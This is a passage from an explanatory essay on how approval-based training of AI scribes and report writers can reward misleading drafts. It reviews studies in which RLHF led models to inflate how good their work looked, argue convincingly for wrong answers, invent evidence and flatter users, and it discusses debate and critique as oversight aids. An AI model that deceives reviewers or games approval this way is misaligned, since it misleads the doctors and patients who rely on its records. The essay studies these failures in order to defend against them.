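Other doctors will remember similar remarks, and the company trains on all their notes together. Let p be the share of doctors who would notice that the allergy was missing. Let q be the share who would change or delete the line if it was there, perhaps because they didn't remember the remark. Then

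average reward with the allergy = 1 − q

average reward without it = 1 − p

If 30% of doctors notice that the allergy is missing and reject the draft, while 5% reject the draft that includes it, the draft with the allergy gets an average reward of 0.95 and the draft without it gets 0.70. Training then favours the better draft, even though 70% of doctors miss the omission. But if only 3% notice, the draft without the allergy gets 0.97, and training favours leaving it out. Forgetful reviewers can therefore still improve the software when enough of them remember the fact, but they can make it worse when almost none do.

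A supplier could instead train the model to reproduce signed notes, including any errors the doctor missed. Dr Amin's call would supply a transcript in which the doctor doubles the metformin dose, paired with a signed note that gives the old dose.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what happened. RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. The paper proves that a system that fully maximises this appearance will have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it makes its work look better than it is, as a scribe would by recording an examination that nobody performed. In "overjustification", it gives up some real quality to make a better impression, as a scribe might by padding a note with reassuring detail.

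### Judging a summary in parts

This problem is larger for books, which human judges rarely have time to read. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that summarised short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. At each step, people compared two summaries and chose the better one. They needed to consider only the text the model had just summarised. Judgements from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

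Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of individual parts, because errors accumulated from one level of summarising to the next.

Some of those errors would have been hard for the judges to see. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A judge with the same passage might well have approved the summary. At the higher levels, judges checked summaries against earlier summaries, so they couldn't notice a detail that an earlier one had dropped.

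Checking a consultation in parts carries a similar risk to relying on a source link that opens the wrong passage. The part of the call where Mrs Cole lists her medicines would seem to confirm the old metformin dose.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who could see the source looked for flaws in summaries of short texts, either alone or with eight criticisms written by a model. They found about 50% more flaws with the criticisms. Some summaries contained a flaw that the summary's writer had planted to mislead them, which they found 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. They did not seem to be accepting bad criticisms, because about the same share of their objections was judged valid in both conditions.

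Most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content, which is encouraging for catching omissions. But the judges still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even though they had the source and no time limit. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not put into words.

A criticism that the doctor sees before sign-off can improve the training data as well as the note. If Dr Amin had seen "The draft omits a reaction to penicillin" beside the relevant remark, the supplier would have learned from the resulting edit that the allergy mattered.

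### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when judges have the source but little time. Small language models either answered questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote computer programs. Judges had three minutes to assess an answer with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to assess a program.

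The researchers trained the story model with two rewards, one modelled on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people approved.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
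|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers. The trained story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The judges spent as much time on the new answers as on the old ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

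In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward model for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a shortened version, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by sounding correct.

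Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher scores no longer came with lower accuracy. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the experiment with human judges. They still consider the danger plausible but think the original figures greatly exaggerate it. In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

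That defence makes the experiment less typical of RLHF but more relevant to sign-off, where the reviewer often has no source either. Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the newer model and again withheld the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the score rose. A missing source can therefore stop training from improving accuracy without necessarily making the answers more misleading.

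In these experiments, the model being trained also lacked most of the story. An AI scribe has the whole transcript, and only the doctor lacks it. The scribe could therefore learn to report the penicillin reaction correctly, but training would reward it little for doing so if few doctors noticed the difference. Neither team tested training in which the model sees the full source and the reviewer does not.

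### Judges who never saw the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied judges who had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. In a debate, two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

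| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to win over a judge. With language models as judges, this made verdicts more accurate when debaters argued opposing sides. It made them less accurate when a single adviser argued unopposed, because persuasion then helped wrong answers more than right ones.

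A draft note is more like the single adviser than the debate, because it gives one unchallenged account. The comparison is loose, since a scribe isn't told to defend a false answer half the time. But it suggests that a second model could improve approvals by reading the transcript and arguing that the draft leaves out Mrs Cole's reaction to penicillin, quoting her words. Dr Amin could judge that objection without remembering the call.

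This method depends on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. A clinic would therefore need to keep the transcript at least until the doctor had settled the objection.

### Which results hold for newer models

All four studies used models that are now several generations old. Later work supports some of their findings, but nobody has repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment with human judges on a current model.

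In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models, including versions of Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without objections from a critic. In three of five pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

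The judges in that study could see the whole problem, so the results concern how well they used evidence they already had. The results still suggest that objections on Dr Amin's screen will help only if they are usually sound and Dr Amin checks them.

People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while results for weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to declines. A supplier that used an LLM judge instead of doctors to approve summaries might therefore lose some of the benefit of adding a critic.

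Other evidence supports the concern that approval can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%. In one of the paper's tests, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A note that accurately describes a patient's heel but leaves out the penicillin allergy could mislead a colleague in much the same way, though unintentionally.

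In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and that this may have contributed to the problem along with other changes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that together the changes weakened its "primary reward signal". OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, and its users were not checking summaries. But they were ordinary customers giving quick approval, as a doctor does when rating a note between appointments.

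### What suppliers say they do with edits

Abridge, an American AI scribe company, has published more about this than most. Its white paper, *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* (Oberst, Liang and Lipton), calls clinicians' edits "a rich signal for modeling purposes" but doesn't explain whether or how those edits enter training. Abridge mainly measures the whole system by the star ratings clinicians can give notes, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for visits in English. The company says on a help page that it uses clinicians' feedback to improve its notes.

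Ratings for visits in Spanish rose from 3.7 to 4.1 within a few months. The notes may well have improved, but ratings would also rise if the drafts had become easier to accept without getting better. Abridge has other checks that help to distinguish these explanations. Clinicians compare notes from the current and proposed systems without knowing which is which, and both auditors and users can highlight a sentence to see the relevant part of the transcript.

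Edits can mislead a model even when the doctor is right. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Abridge and two universities, examined one section of the notes from 30,000 real visits. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. A doctor might have added a recent test result or something a colleague mentioned. A model trained to reproduce such additions may learn to invent similar details for other patients.

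Jeong and colleagues tested this using hospital records from a public dataset. They had three small language models draft summaries and a larger one simulate doctors' edits. Training on all the edits brought the drafts closer to what doctors had written but also increased unsupported content. When the researchers first removed the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal taste, they kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the increase in unsupported content. The paper does not say that Abridge trains its live product this way.

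These results complicate the case for having a participant sign. Details a doctor adds from having been in the room improve the record, but the supplier has to filter them out before training, which it can do only by comparing each edit with the source. Filtering also can't supply a correction nobody made, so Mrs Cole's allergy would still be missing from the training data.

Some suppliers make bolder claims with less detail. In *How AI Scribes Learn from Physician Edits*, a marketing article for the scribe company S10.AI, Dave attributes the improvement of the company's product to RLHF. This is an advertising claim and isn't evidence of how well the method works.

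Axon told police departments in *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) that their data "is not used to train future Axon AI models". However, Axon does compare drafts with submitted reports to guide improvements, and a language model summarises the edits, including added evidence and witness statements.

Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a feature that compares a department's drafts with its finished reports, extracts rules about style and format, and applies them to future drafts. The system keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of the draft-report pairs, and it deletes its copies of the reports within six hours. This can be consistent with the 2024 promise, because a list of rules can change what the software writes without retraining the underlying model.

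The 60% threshold should exclude nearly all factual corrections, which rarely recur from one case to the next, but it would not exclude a department's bad habits. Axon gives "preferred terminology" as an example of what the software could learn, and terminology can affect meaning. If most officers changed "grabbed" to "guided", the software might start writing "guided" by itself. This is an inference from the design, and Axon describes no such case.

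These companies say they collect edits and ratings and use them to improve their products. None describes rewarding a draft simply because somebody signed it, as happens in the example of Mrs Cole's call. It is unknown whether approval by people who didn't have the source has already made any scribe or report writer less accurate.

### How a participant differs from these judges

The judges in the experiments were unfamiliar with the material, whereas a doctor took part in the conversation and remembers some of it. Doctors' approvals should therefore be a better training signal than the experiments suggest. The advantage should be greatest for the doctors' own decisions and advice, and smaller for what patients said about allergies, family history or the timing of symptoms.

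A participant also has a stake in the result, whereas the paid judges had only a small bonus for being correct. Fear of a complaint may make a doctor read more carefully, but it may also make them prefer wording that would help them in a dispute, such as a firm statement that the patient was warned. An officer who approves a report about their own use of force has an even stronger interest in how it reads. Software trained on such approvals could learn to favour the signer's account, and experiments with disinterested judges would not reveal that risk.

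A supplier can avoid much of this by basing the reward on the source. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. A scribe company could do something similar with a sample of notes that reviewers had compared in full with the recordings. It would need a separate sample to measure the results, because software tuned on one set of notes usually looks better on that set than on new ones.
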